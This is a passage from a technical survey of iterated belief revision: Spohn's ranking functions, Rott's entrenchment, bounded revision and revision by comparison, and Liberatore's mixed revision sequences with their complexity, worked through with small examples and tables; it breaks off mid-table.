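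His other complaint was that lexicographic revision is too strong. It puts even the least plausible A-world ahead of every world where A is false, which only "the most certain information" could justify.

He then tried moving only the most plausible A-worlds to the front, which is minimal revision. The agent still cannot undo a revision. If she starts with the two birds tied and the two non-birds tied behind them, seeing that the animal is red puts the red bird ahead of the other bird. If she had started with that new ordering, the observation would have changed nothing, so she cannot tell from the result which ordering she had before. The order of the evidence also still matters, as it did for the observer who learned "it is a bird" and "it is red" with all four worlds tied at the start.

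This time Spohn found the rule too weak, because the agent gives up A as soon as anything that follows from A and her other beliefs turns out to be false. This is why the expert's report made the observer lose her belief about the colour. Eleven years later, in *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Spohn was surprised that researchers were still discussing methods like Boutilier's, which he had already found "clearly inadequate".

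Spohn concluded from these failures that an input should include a degree of firmness as well as a proposition. Lexicographic revision accepts evidence as firmly as possible and minimal revision as weakly as possible, but no single degree of firmness is right for all evidence. He also concluded that the model should keep the empty levels, so the distances between worlds matter as well as their order.

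### Ranking functions

A ranking function κ gives each world a degree of disbelief, or rank, and gives a proposition the lowest rank of any world where it is true. At least one world must have rank 0. Spohn compares the worlds to runners in a race and a proposition to a team that does as well as its best member. He allowed infinite ordinal numbers as ranks, but whole numbers are enough here.

The agent believes A when κ(not A) is greater than 0, and this number is the firmness of her belief. If κ(A) and κ(not A) are both 0, she has no opinion about A.

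When she learns A with firmness α, her new ranks are:

κ′(x) = κ(x) − κ(A), if A is true in x

κ′(x) = κ(x) − κ(not A) + α, if A is false in x

The subtractions bring the most plausible world in each group to rank 0. The rule then raises all the worlds where A is false by α, so "not A" has rank α and she believes A with firmness α. Worlds in the same group all move by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same.

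The same rule covers other changes of belief. If she already believes A, an α above the belief's present firmness strengthens it, a lower α weakens it, and an equal α changes nothing. If α is 0, she has no opinion about A afterwards. Giving up a belief in this way is called a contraction.

### The strange animal at different degrees of firmness

Suppose the two bird worlds have rank 0 and the two non-bird worlds have rank 1. The observer sees that the animal is red. "It is red" and "it is not red" both have rank 0, so she leaves the ranks of the red worlds unchanged and adds α to the ranks of the two non-red worlds.

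| World | Before | Firmness 1 | Firmness 2 | Infinite firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red non-bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird of another colour | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| Non-bird of another colour | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |

At firmness 1, the red non-bird is tied with the bird of another colour, an ordering that none of the three standard policies produces. Firmness 2 gives the lexicographic order. Infinite firmness amounts to conditioning, because no finite shift can make a world's infinite rank finite again.

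The rank ∞ is higher than any ordinal number. In 1988, Spohn did not allow any world to have it, because he wanted every belief to remain open to revision. Someone who disbelieved a proposition to the maximal degree would have to disbelieve it forever. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn 2007) does allow rank ∞ when the agent is absolutely certain of the evidence.

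After a shift with firmness α, the most plausible world where A is false has rank α, and the least plausible A-world has its old rank minus κ(A). The result is therefore lexicographic exactly when α is greater than the difference between the highest and lowest ranks of the A-worlds. The red worlds have ranks 0 and 1, so α must be greater than 1.

This threshold can rise from one revision to the next. After the observer has learned "it is red" at firmness 2, the non-bird worlds have ranks 1 and 3. To revise lexicographically by "it is not a bird", she now needs a firmness greater than 2. If the ranks of the A-worlds have no upper limit, no finite firmness is enough.

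No positive firmness gives the order that minimal revision would produce here. Minimal revision would leave the two non-birds tied, but conditioning gives them ranks 1 and 1 + α. More generally, if the agent does not already believe A, and an A-world that is not among the most plausible A-worlds is tied with a world where A is false, minimal revision keeps the tie and conditioning with any positive α breaks it.

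Aravanis (2025), in *Darwiche and Pearl's Iterated Belief Revision*, proves a more general result for surprising evidence. A policy for updating orderings can match the beliefs produced by rank shifts, even if firmness varies with each input, only if it satisfies the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates and Independence. Minimal revision violates Independence. Lexicographic revision satisfies all five postulates, and when there are finitely many worlds, rank shifts with high enough firmness always reproduce it.

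Aravanis also shows that satisfying these postulates is not enough. In his counterexample, an agent ranks world a first, b and c tied second, then d, then e. Her policy gives these orders:

- If she learns that neither a nor b is the actual world: c, d, a, b, e.
- If she learns instead that neither a nor c is the actual world: b, a, d, e, c.

Both revisions satisfy the postulates. But in the first result, a and b lie between d and e, so the distance from a to b must be smaller than the distance from d to e. In the second, d and e lie between a and c, so the distance from d to e must be smaller than the distance from a to c. Rank shifts do not change these distances, because each pair of worlds moves together, so a must be closer to b than to c. This is a contradiction, because b and c started out tied and must therefore be equally far from a.

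### Undoing revisions and changing their order

An agent with a ranking function can undo a revision. Suppose the observer learns "it is red" at firmness 2 and then realises that the light was too poor to judge colours. She applies the rule again with firmness 0, which lowers the two worlds where the animal is not red by 2. This returns all four worlds to their original ranks and restores the ties between them.

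Spohn proves that an agent can always undo a revision of finite firmness by resetting A to its old firmness or, if she used to disbelieve A, by resetting "not A" to its old firmness. She has to remember the old firmness, because her new ranks do not record it. She can't undo a revision of infinite firmness.

He also proves that the order of two inputs A and B makes no difference if "A and B", "A but not B" and "B but not A" all have rank 0 at the start, whatever the rank of "neither A nor B". The result holds under wider conditions, which he does not state because they are less illuminating.

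One such condition is that A and B are independent, so that changing the firmness of one does not change the firmness of the other. Colour and kind are independent in the animal example. If the observer learns "it is red" at firmness 2 and "it is not a bird" at firmness 1, in either order, the red non-bird ends up at 0, the red bird at 1, the non-red non-bird at 2 and the non-red bird at 3.

This does not fully answer Spohn's objection to lexicographic revision. If she learns "it is a red non-bird" in a single report with a single firmness, the two birds rise by the same amount and stay tied, whereas two separate reports put them at different ranks. Spohn has a more general rule, modelled on Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence in probability theory, in which the input is a ranking of several alternatives. This rule can reproduce the effect of the two reports, but only if someone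 specifies a rank for each combination of colour and kind.

The order can also matter when A and B are relevant to each other. Because α fixes the firmness of a belief after the revision, the agent always believes the latest input exactly as firmly as specified, but revising by it may change how firmly the agent believes the earlier input.

Prakash Shenoy suggested in 1991 that the number should instead measure the size of the shift, an idea that Spohn calls more natural in a way. The agent then adds n to the rank of every world where A is false and lowers all ranks equally so that the lowest is 0 again. The order of the inputs never affects the result, because the added numbers have the same sum in any order.

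In the answering machine example, if the listener starts with no opinion and each message has a shift of 1, she ends up believing the two friends who agree, with firmness 1, whichever message she plays last. But she might not believe a report if she disbelieved it too firmly beforehand, so this version violates the Success postulate.

Darwiche and Pearl proposed a rule that satisfies Success and doesn't require the evidence to come with a number. The agent subtracts κ(A) from the rank of each A-world and adds 1 to the rank of every other world. This is Spohn's rule with α set to one more than the old rank of "not A". If she did not already believe A, she now believes it with firmness 1, and each further report of A raises the firmness by 1.

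The observer of the animal gets the right answer with this rule. After she sees that the animal is red and hears that it is not a bird, the red non-bird has rank 0, the red bird and the other non-bird have rank 1, and the bird of another colour has rank 2. She also becomes more convinced that the animal is a bird when a ranger and a zoologist confirm it, which does not happen under minimal revision. But a single contrary report still overrides any number of earlier ones. If she hears three times that the animal is red and then once that it is not, she believes with firmness 1 that it is not red. With Shenoy's version and shifts of 1, she would still believe with firmness 2 that it is red.

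### What distances add to an ordering

Distances let us represent how one proposition bears on another. Spohn gives the example of someone who believes that a job candidate will be hired and does not know whether she speaks French. Her speaking French would be another reason to expect that she will be hired. If we represent only what he believes, we can't capture this, because he believes she will be hired both before and after he learns that she speaks French. With ranks, we can say that the news makes his belief firmer.

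Ranks can also distinguish the two versions of the party, which have the same plausibility ordering. In both, the world where neither Sam nor Pam goes has rank 0, and each world where only one of them goes has rank 1. If their plans are unrelated, the world where both go has rank 2, the sum of the ranks of "Sam goes" and "Pam goes". If the agent thinks they avoid each other, that world has a higher rank, say 5.

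She now learns that Pam is going, with firmness 1. The world where only Sam goes rises to rank 2, while the world where both go falls to rank 1 in the first version and 4 in the second. When she then learns that Sam is going, in the first version she believes that both are going, and in the second that only Sam is, as Booth and Chandler wanted. If the report about Pam had come with firmness 4 or more, she would have kept believing that Pam was going in the second version too.

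### Do the numbers mean anything?

Infinitely many ranking functions correspond to each ordering, because a ranking function can have empty levels (Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues 2024). A single revision reveals only the order of the worlds, so critics can ask what it means to say that one world has rank 2 and another rank 5. Spohn takes the objection seriously and compares it to an earlier one about numerical utilities, which became acceptable only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences that meet certain conditions determine them.

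In 1999, Spohn answered that a theoretical quantity can be meaningful even if we cannot define it in terms of observations. He did not expect this to persuade his critics, so he also argued that differences in rank show up in an agent's beliefs if she changes her mind several times.

Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, developed this into a method for measuring ranks. The method uses contractions because there is only one way to stop believing A, whereas coming to believe it requires choosing a firmness α.

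Suppose Clara and Dan both believe that the animal is a red bird and rank the four worlds in the same order. The table lists their ranks for the red bird, the bird of another colour, the red non-bird and the non-bird of another colour, in that order.

| Stage | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 4, 5 |
| After giving up "it is a bird" | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 0, 1 |
| After giving up "it is red" | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

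Clara and Dan now disagree about what the animal is if it is not red: Clara believes it is a bird, and Dan believes it is not. This is because Clara started with a smaller distance between the two birds than between the two non-birds, while Dan started with a larger one. The ordering does not record this difference, but two contractions were enough to reveal it.

Spohn outlines a general method that begins by finding the order of the ranks. If an agent has to give up "A and B" and stops believing A, she believed A no more firmly than B. Longer series of contractions then show which of two distances is greater, as in the example. Finally, measurement theory turns these comparisons into numbers. The numbers form a ratio scale, like lengths, so we can change them only by multiplying them all by the same positive number. We can meaningfully say that one belief is twice as firm as another, but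 not that a belief's firmness is 2 rather than 20.

Exact numbers require many more propositions than the animal example provides. If Clara's last world had rank 6 instead of 5, we could not detect the difference by any series of contractions, because the other worlds' ranks are too close together to measure so large a distance. Spohn therefore assumes that every proposition of finite rank has the same rank as several others that exclude one another, and that the agent's state contains enough different distances to compare. He also assumes that no distance is infinitely larger than another.

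The agent's contractions must also follow certain laws. For example, if she disbelieves two propositions that cannot both be true, it must not matter which disbelief she gives up first. Spohn finds the laws convincing but admits that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions. If an agent's contractions violate the laws, the theorem does not give her any ranks.

The result still counters the objection that ranks are arbitrary, because if an agent meets these conditions, different ranking functions lead to different beliefs after some series of contractions, unless the functions differ only in their unit.

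Huber interprets the numbers differently, as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources it would take to make an agent stop disbelieving a proposition. This fits Shenoy's version of the rule well, since each such source can count as a shift of 1. It also helps to explain why the same news should have a different firmness when it comes from a weather forecast, a trusted friend or looking out of the window. But real sources are rarely independent or minimally reliable, so Huber treats the ones in his definition as idealisations.

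Spohn also relates ranks to probabilities. Let ε be an infinitely small positive number, and suppose a proposition of rank n has a probability of about εⁿ. The sum of two such probabilities has the same order of magnitude as the larger one, so the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks. Dividing one such probability by another subtracts their exponents, so his rule subtracts ranks where the rule for probabilities divides. Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, also describe ranks as orders of magnitude of probabilities.

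We can use the measurement theorem to determine an agent's present ranks, but not how firmly she should believe the next report. Spohn regards that question as outside the theory. His rule describes how a change in one belief should affect the rest, and he thinks we cannot reasonably assess whether the initial change is rational. Anyone using the rule must still choose a number for every piece of evidence. Rott tries to avoid choosing numbers by comparing the evidence with a belief the agent already has.

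## Rott's comparison without numbers

Rott compares beliefs by their entrenchment, or how hard the agent would find it to give them up. He explains this with a test in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*. Suppose the agent learns that A and B are not both true. If she then gives up A and keeps B, B is more entrenched than A.

In a plausibility ordering, B is more entrenched than A when the most plausible worlds where A is false are more plausible than the most plausible worlds where B is false. Spohn would say that the agent believes B more firmly, but entrenchment does not measure how much more firmly. Logical truths are false in no world, so they have the highest entrenchment. Sentences the agent does not believe are false in some of the most plausible worlds, so they all have the lowest entrenchment.

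Logic constrains entrenchment in two ways. If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. The second condition does not hold for probability. If two independent beliefs each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81.

The ranking of sentences carries the same information as the ordering of worlds, and *Two-Dimensional Belief Change* (Rott 2007) gives translations in both directions. For example, world x comes before world y exactly when "x is not the actual world" is less entrenched than "y is not the actual world".

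### Revising a short list of sentences

Even four worlds give sixteen propositions to rank, so in *Shifting Priorities* Rott describes an agent by a prioritized base, a short list of sentences from which we can work out the full ranking. Worlds where every sentence on the list is true are the most plausible. The position of any other world depends only on the highest-priority sentence that is false in it. The higher that sentence is on the list, the less plausible the world.

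Suppose an observer believes that an animal is a red bird, and is surer that it is a bird than that it is red. With the lowest priority on the left, her list is:

it is red ≺ it is a bird ≺ a tautology

The red bird comes first, the bird of another colour second, and the two non-birds are tied for third. The tautology is at the top because Rott treats worlds where the top sentence is false as inaccessible. A tautology is true in every world, so the observer rules none out.

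She now walks round the animal and finds that the red was only the evening light. Each policy has its own rule for adding the new sentence A, in this case "it is not red":

- Conditioning joins A to the top sentence with "and".
- Lexicographic revision puts A above the whole old list. Above A it adds a copy of the old list, with each sentence H replaced by "H or A".
- Minimal revision puts A at the bottom. Reading down from the top, it finds the level at which the old sentences first imply "not A". It replaces each sentence H at or below that level by "H or A" and leaves the higher ones alone.

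The sentences of the form "H or A" preserve the old order among the worlds where A is false. These sentences are true in every A-world, so they never make an A-world less plausible.

| Policy | New list, lowest priority first | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision | not red ≺ bird ≺ tautology | bird of another colour; red bird; both non-birds (tied) |
| Lexicographic revision | bird ≺ not red ≺ bird or not red ≺ tautology | bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour; red bird; red non-bird |
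| Conditioning | bird ≺ not red | bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour |

The lists omit sentences that follow from higher ones, and they omit "it is red" where it contradicts a higher one, because neither affects the ordering.

We get the same orderings by applying the policies directly to the worlds. In the lexicographic list, for instance, every sentence is true for the non-red bird. The highest false sentence is "bird" for the non-red non-bird, "not red" for the red bird, and "bird or not red" for the red non-bird. This puts both non-red worlds ahead of both red ones, with the bird first in each pair, as the definition requires.

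The lists also explain Rott's names for the policies. Conservative revision (minimal revision) puts the new sentence at the bottom, moderate revision (lexicographic revision) in the middle, and radical revision (conditioning) at the top.

The position of the new sentence on the list affects what the observer believes after the next revision. Suppose she now learns that the animal is not a bird. She has to give up "bird" and everything below it on the list. She loses her opinion about the colour if she used minimal revision, which put "not red" below "bird", but keeps it if she used lexicographic revision, which put "not red" above "bird".

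### What each policy gets right

In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief, Part I*, Rott (1999) distinguishes several kinds of coherence we might want from an agent. Synchronic coherence means her beliefs at any time are consistent and include everything that follows from them. Dispositional coherence means her responses to different possible inputs all fit a single ordering. Diachronic coherence means her successive states differ as little as possible. His later work adds temporal coherence, a principled attitude to whether information is old or new.

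Minimal revision is best at diachronic coherence, because it leaves most of the ordering unchanged. Rott finds it temporally incoherent, though, and prefers lexicographic revision on that point. Conditioning treats old and new evidence alike, but makes all of it permanent.

Rott also objects to how firmly lexicographic revision accepts evidence. In *Bounded Revision*, Rott imagines someone who hears who the prime minister of Poland is, and for whom a world where humans have seven heads is inaccessible. If lexicographic revision applied to all worlds, a world with this prime minister and seven-headed humans would become more plausible than any world with a different prime minister. Rott therefore keeps inaccessible worlds inaccessible. But a world that the person finds merely far-fetched can still move above all the worlds with a different prime minister.

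### Bounded revision

Rott instead attaches a second sentence, the reference sentence R, to each piece of evidence A. The instruction is to accept A as long as R holds along with it, "and just a little more". The agent goes through the levels of her ordering, starting with the most plausible and looking only at the A-worlds, until she reaches a level with an A-world where R is false. She moves all the A-worlds up to and including that level to the front, in their old order, and leaves the other worlds behind them in their old order.

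If R is a contradiction, it is already false in the most plausible A-worlds, so only those move and the result is minimal revision. If R is a tautology, it is never false, so all the A-worlds move and the result is lexicographic revision. Rott admits that it is odd for lexicographic revision, which he calls "moderate", to be an extreme.

Bounded revision lies between these extremes and can do better than either. We can return to the professional archer who misses a target at five yards. Suppose we meet a woman we take for an amateur, and we think an amateur might hit the bull's-eye, hit the outer ring or miss. A professional would most plausibly hit the bull's-eye, less plausibly hit the outer ring, and least plausibly miss. We then hear that she is a professional, and we take "she will hit the bull's-eye" as the reference sentence.

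| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Before | all three amateur worlds (tied); professional, bull's-eye; professional, outer ring; professional, miss |
| After minimal revision | professional, bull's-eye; all three amateur worlds (tied); professional, outer ring; professional, miss |
| After bounded revision | professional, bull's-eye; professional, outer ring; all three amateur worlds (tied); professional, miss |
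| After lexicographic revision | professional, bull's-eye; professional, outer ring; professional, miss; all three amateur worlds (tied) |

If she then hits the outer ring, we should probably still believe that she is a professional, and if she misses, we should probably give up that belief. Under minimal revision we give it up in both cases, and under lexicographic revision we keep it in both. Bounded revision gives the right answer both times.

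In the notation used earlier for what an agent believes after learning A and then B, the equation for bounded revision is:

Bel(A, B) = Bel(A and B) if B is compatible with Bel(A and (if R, then B)), and Bel(B) otherwise.

If R is a contradiction, "if R, then B" is trivially true, and we get the condition for minimal revision, that B is compatible with Bel(A). If R is a tautology, "if R, then B" is equivalent to B, so the condition is only that A is consistent with B.

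Bounded revision satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for any reference sentence R. The choice of R affects how easily the agent will give up A, but not what she believes immediately after learning it. After the revision, A is immediately above R in entrenchment.

In the archer example, the natural choice of R, "She will hit the target", leads to lexicographic revision. The first professional world where R is false is the one where she misses, so the "little more" includes that world too. Rott considers a stricter version that stops before the first level where R fails, with which this choice of R works. But if R is false in one of the most plausible A-worlds, the strict version moves nothing, so the agent does not come to believe surprising evidence. This is one of his reasons for preferring the other version.

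### Revision by comparison

An earlier proposal, Fermé and Rott's *Revision by comparison* (2004), also uses a reference sentence, R. It considers the instruction to accept A at least as firmly as R. In their example, a colleague tells us that Graham is negotiating with a very large company. When we ask how sure he is, he says this is at least as well confirmed as the offer Graham has had from a medium-sized company. The colleague can make this comparison even though he might find it hard to give a number.

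To follow the instruction, the agent finds the most plausible worlds where R is false. Any world that comes before them and in which A is false moves back to their level. Suppose she believes that Graham has the offer and is not negotiating:

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | offer, not negotiating | offer, negotiating |
| Second | offer, negotiating | offer, not negotiating; no offer, not negotiating (tied) |
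| Third | no offer, not negotiating | no offer, negotiating |
| Fourth | no offer, negotiating | |

She now believes that Graham is negotiating and still believes that he has the offer. But the two worlds where he is not negotiating, which used to be on different levels, are now tied. If she then learns that he is not negotiating, she will no longer have an opinion about the offer, although nobody has cast doubt on it. The tie violates the Darwiche-Pearl postulate DP2, which requires worlds where the evidence is false to keep their order.

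Revision by comparison can also fail to make her believe the evidence. If she disbelieves A at least as firmly as she believes R, she cannot raise A to the level of R, so she gives up R and does not accept A. This is reasonable if the colleague's remark is a claim about how two pieces of information compare, since she can make the comparison true by trusting the offer less.

The two methods also differ in what they do with extreme reference sentences:

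| Reference sentence | Bounded revision | Revision by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | minimal revision | no change |
| A tautology | lexicographic revision | conditioning |

A tautology is a suitable reference sentence for revision by comparison when the agent regards the evidence "as sure as fate", in Fermé and Rott's phrase.

Bounded revision tends to add levels to the ordering, while revision by comparison tends to merge them. An agent who starts with all worlds tied cannot learn much by comparison alone. Her only reference sentences are logical truths, so she can only condition. Fermé and Rott suggest combining revision by comparison with a method that creates new levels, such as minimal revision, but then she has to decide when to use each.

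That difficulty is general. *Shifting Priorities* covers twenty-seven operations that don't use numbers, and Rott concludes that the trouble with such methods is an "embarrassment of riches", rather than the poverty that defenders of numbers suppose. He knows of no theory that specifies which operation an agent should apply in which situation.

### Is least change the principle behind the AGM theory?

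Boutilier read the AGM theory as holding that an agent should give up as little as possible, and he argued for minimal revision by extending this ideal to conditional beliefs. Rott calls it a "pure myth" that existing theories of belief revision rest on this ideal.

His evidence is full meet revision, which Boutilier called paranoid. It satisfies all eight AGM postulates, yet an agent who uses it discards all her old beliefs when evidence contradicts them. Vacuity requires her to keep her old beliefs only when the evidence is compatible with them. Superexpansion and Subexpansion constrain how her beliefs after one input relate to her beliefs after another, not how her new beliefs relate to her old ones. So when evidence contradicts her beliefs, no postulate requires her to keep any of the ones she could still hold.

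In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that it is hard to say what the smallest change to a set of beliefs would be. Suppose an agent with our usual four worlds believes that the animal is a red bird, and learns that it is not a bird. She might now believe only that it is not a bird, or that it is a red non-bird. The second option looks more conservative because it keeps her belief about the colour, but it also gives her a new belief, "it is red and not a bird", which the first does not. Across the sixteen propositions, she loses six beliefs and gains two under the first option, and loses four and gains four under the second, so both options make eight changes.

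Rott proves that the problem is general. If she could adopt either of two different sets of beliefs after learning surprising evidence A, and both are consistent and logically closed, then at least one contains a sentence C that the other lacks. Adopting the set with C adds the belief "A and C", which the other set doesn't contain. Adopting the other set removes her old belief "not A or C", which the set with C keeps. So the changes needed to reach one set never include all the changes needed to reach the other.

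A second version of the ideal says that when beliefs conflict with the evidence, the agent should give up the least entrenched. This version can also fail. Suppose she ranks four worlds from most to least plausible: a red bird, a bird of another colour, a red non-bird and a non-bird of another colour. She believes "it is red" and "if it is red, it is a bird", which together imply that it is a bird. "It is red" is less entrenched because it is false in the second world, while the conditional is true in the first two worlds and false in the third. But if she learns that the animal is not a bird, the red non-bird becomes the most plausible world, so she keeps "it is red" and gives up the more entrenched conditional.

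The best defence of Boutilier against these arguments is that an agent's state is her whole ordering, so change should be measured there. The smallest change to an ordering is well defined. Minimal revision makes only the changes that the AGM postulates require, so every other policy that satisfies the postulates makes those changes too, and perhaps more. Full meet revision is then not a problem for his view, because an agent who revises in this way has an ordering in which all the worlds she disbelieves are tied. She therefore has no preferences among them to preserve.

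Rott accepts that richer states make the idea of least change precise, and he had worked out a version of minimal revision in terms of entrenchment, but he objects to the rule's results. Besides the case of the red animal, he gives one in which the rule preserves an old belief. An agent believes that Barney is either French or Flemish, with no preference between the two. She learns that he is not French, which puts the Flemish world first and the French world second. Then she learns that he is not Flemish, and the French world moves to first place. She ends up believing that Barney is French, although she was told that he is not and nobody has withdrawn that report. Lexicographic revision would lead her to conclude that he is neither.

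Rott disputes the claim that the AGM theory already assumes people ought to be conservative about their beliefs. He takes no position on whether they ought to be. If he is right, Boutilier can still define least change exactly, but he cannot use the AGM theory to justify pursuing it. He needs a separate argument that new evidence should disturb the agent's old preferences among worlds as little as possible, and it is hard to see what that argument could be in Barney's case.

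## Matching the policy to the source and scope of the evidence

An agent does not have to treat all her evidence the same way. Barney's case is an objection to using minimal revision for reports that she has good reason to trust, but a weaker one to using it for gossip. Van Benthem and *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008) both build belief revision into dynamic epistemic logic. Researchers in that field read the three policies as responses to different sources. On this reading, an agent should condition if she knows that her source is infallible, revise lexicographically if she trusts it strongly, and revise minimally if she barely trusts it.

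### Policies as degrees of trust

Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, develops this idea from an example of Spohn's. Someone may learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensational newspaper story, from a famous zoologist's article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. The information is the same each time, but each source gives her more reason to be certain of it than the last. Rodenhäuser attributes the difference to her trust in each source, and represents trust as a plan for changing her mind. Like any revision policy, this plan gives her next state for each state she might be in and each thing the source might tell her.

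We can compare two sources by checking whether one makes the other redundant. Seeing the tigers makes the newspaper story about them redundant, but seeing them is still informative after reading the story. The same test puts the three policies in order. Conditioning on A leaves only A-worlds, so revising by A again under either of the other policies changes nothing. After lexicographic revision by A, minimal revision by A changes nothing, but conditioning on A can still delete worlds. After minimal revision by A, both of the other policies can still change the ordering.

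Rodenhäuser calls hearing A from a source redundant when it would leave the agent's state unchanged, and he links each kind of trust to the kind of belief in A that she has in that case. For minimal revision this is plain belief, and for conditioning it is knowledge, in the sense that A is true in all her worlds. For lexicographic revision it is what Smets, in *Learning by Questions and Answers*, calls strong belief: there is at least one A-world, and every A-world is more plausible than every world where A is false. An agent gives up a strong belief only when she learns something she knows is incompatible with it. Smets's example is the presumption of innocence, which a jury should believe strongly at the start of a trial. A jury that took this literally would acquit unless the evidence made innocence impossible, a stricter standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

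The reading is least convincing for sources that the agent barely trusts. Under minimal revision she always believes such a source, even when it contradicts her and we might expect her not to, and she only gives the belief up more easily later. Improvement operators suit low trust better. *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2026) describes them as making the evidence more plausible without always making the agent believe it. One of them moves the A-worlds forward by about one level at a time, so she may have to hear A several times before she believes it.

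### Computing later beliefs from present ones

Dynamic epistemic logic has laws for working out what an agent will believe after a revision. Let B(C | D) mean that she believes C given D, and let [⇑A] mean "after lexicographic revision by A". If A, C and D are about the world and not about her beliefs, the law for lexicographic revision is:

- If "A and D" is true in at least one of her worlds, [⇑A]B(C | D) ↔ B(C | A and D).
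- Otherwise, [⇑A]B(C | D) ↔ B(C | D).

The left side of each line describes her beliefs after the revision, and the right side describes only her present beliefs. The law restates the earlier equation for lexicographic revision in a formal language that lets us apply it repeatedly.

Suppose we want to know whether the observer of the strange animal will believe that it is red after learning "it is red" and then "it is not a bird". Plain belief is belief given a tautology, so we need two steps:

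1. [⇑not a bird]B(red) ↔ B(red | not a bird)
2. [⇑red]B(red | not a bird) ↔ B(red | red and not a bird)

The last condition is trivially true, so she will believe that the animal is red. The first line of the law for minimal revision applies only if D is compatible with what she believes given A. Given that the animal is red, she believes it is a bird, so the second step leads to B(red | not a bird) instead. This is false at the start, so she will not believe that the animal is red.

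Van Benthem calls such laws reduction axioms. We can apply them repeatedly to a sentence about revised beliefs until it mentions only present conditional beliefs. In his words, the present "already contains the epistemic future". The method would fail if the language could express only plain beliefs, because agents like Abe and Bob have the same plain beliefs now but different ones after the same news.

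### Sequences that mix policies

In *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, Liberatore lets each input have its own policy. In his main example, the choice of policy depends on the scope of the evidence as well as its source. A friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter finds no bird and concludes that both men were making fun of him, so he stops believing there was anything red. Minimal revision gives this result. A policeman then tells him that it is illegal to hunt red animals. This general rule holds whether or not there is a bird in the thicket, so the hunter should accept it by lexicographic revision.

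Source and scope can favour different policies. Suppose the hunter completely trusts the postman, whose remark is only about the colour of the bird. The hunter's trust favours lexicographic revision, but the remark's narrow scope favours minimal revision. Like Bruno, the hunter can state the condition explicitly and revise lexicographically by "if there is a bird in the thicket, it is red".

A sequence that mixes policies can succeed where each policy alone fails. Suppose the observer of the strange animal sees clearly that it is red and revises lexicographically. A passer-by who has barely glanced at the animal then says it is not a bird, and the observer revises minimally.

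| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Start | red bird and bird of another colour (tied); red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied) |
| After lexicographic revision by "it is red" | red bird; red non-bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour |
| After minimal revision by "it is not a bird" | red non-bird; red bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour |

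She now learns that the animal is not a red non-bird, so either she or the passer-by was wrong. She concludes that it is a red bird, trusting her own eyes. If she had used lexicographic revision both times, or minimal revision both times, she would have concluded it was a non-bird of another colour.

Liberatore reduces the ten operations he studies, which include minimal, restrained and very radical revision, to three basic ones:

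- Lexicographic revision by A moves the A-worlds to the front.
- Refinement by A splits levels by breaking ties in favour of A-worlds, like the first step of restrained revision.
- Severe antiwithdrawal by A merges levels. It ties all the worlds from the front down to the first level that contains an A-world, so the agent stops disbelieving A.

Minimal revision by A, for example, is lexicographic revision by a stronger proposition, one that is true only in the most plausible A-worlds. In the table, that proposition is "it is red and not a bird". Very radical revision takes three steps. Lexicographic revision by "not A" moves the worlds where A is false ahead of the A-worlds, severe antiwithdrawal by A makes them all equally plausible, and lexicographic revision by A then puts the A-worlds ahead of them.

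If all worlds are tied at the start, we can rewrite any such series using lexicographic revision alone. For instance, refining by A after a series of lexicographic revisions has the same effect as revising by A first, because in both cases A only breaks the ties that the other inputs leave. Refinement therefore suits evidence that the agent trusts less than everything she has already learned. It partly solves the problem of a weak report that follows a strong one, since she can give the weak report the lowest priority without remembering the earlier reports.

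### How hard it is to compute the beliefs

Thirty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a billion worlds, so a computer often cannot store a whole ordering world by world. Liberatore's method stores the list of inputs instead. It applies the procedure described earlier to the lexicographic inputs, from latest to earliest, and then to any refinements, from earliest to latest.

Each step requires checking whether certain sentences can all be true together. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. Liberatore proves that deciding whether the agent believes a given sentence after a series of revisions is complete for a class called Δ₂ᵖ, which means it is one of the hardest problems in that class. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems we could solve in polynomial time if we had instant answers to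 NP questions, where each question may depend on earlier answers. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The result holds for lexicographic revision alone, minimal revision alone and mixtures of the operations he studies, so mixing policies does not move the problem into a harder class.

Very radical revision is easier. If all worlds are tied at the start and each input is consistent, the agent ends up believing what follows from the longest consistent run of her most recent inputs. Extending an inconsistent run never makes it consistent, so we can find the longest consistent run by binary search, which takes about ten NP queries for a thousand inputs.

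Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues (2020), in *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*, find that a logarithmic number of questions is also enough for a single revision if the agent stores her ordering as a list of sentences, one for each level. This holds for every policy that satisfies the AGM postulates, because they all produce the same beliefs after one revision. The policies differ in how quickly the list can grow. Minimal revision adds at most one level each time, but lexicographic revision can double the number of levels, so ten logically independent inputs can turn one level into 1,024.

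### Which orderings a policy can reach

Postulates restrict what an agent may do with an input. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore instead studies what he calls a policy's abilities, meaning which orderings an agent who follows the policy can reach with the right series of inputs.

| Can the agent always | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision | Very radical revision |
|---|---|---|---|
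| get from all worlds tied to any ordering? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
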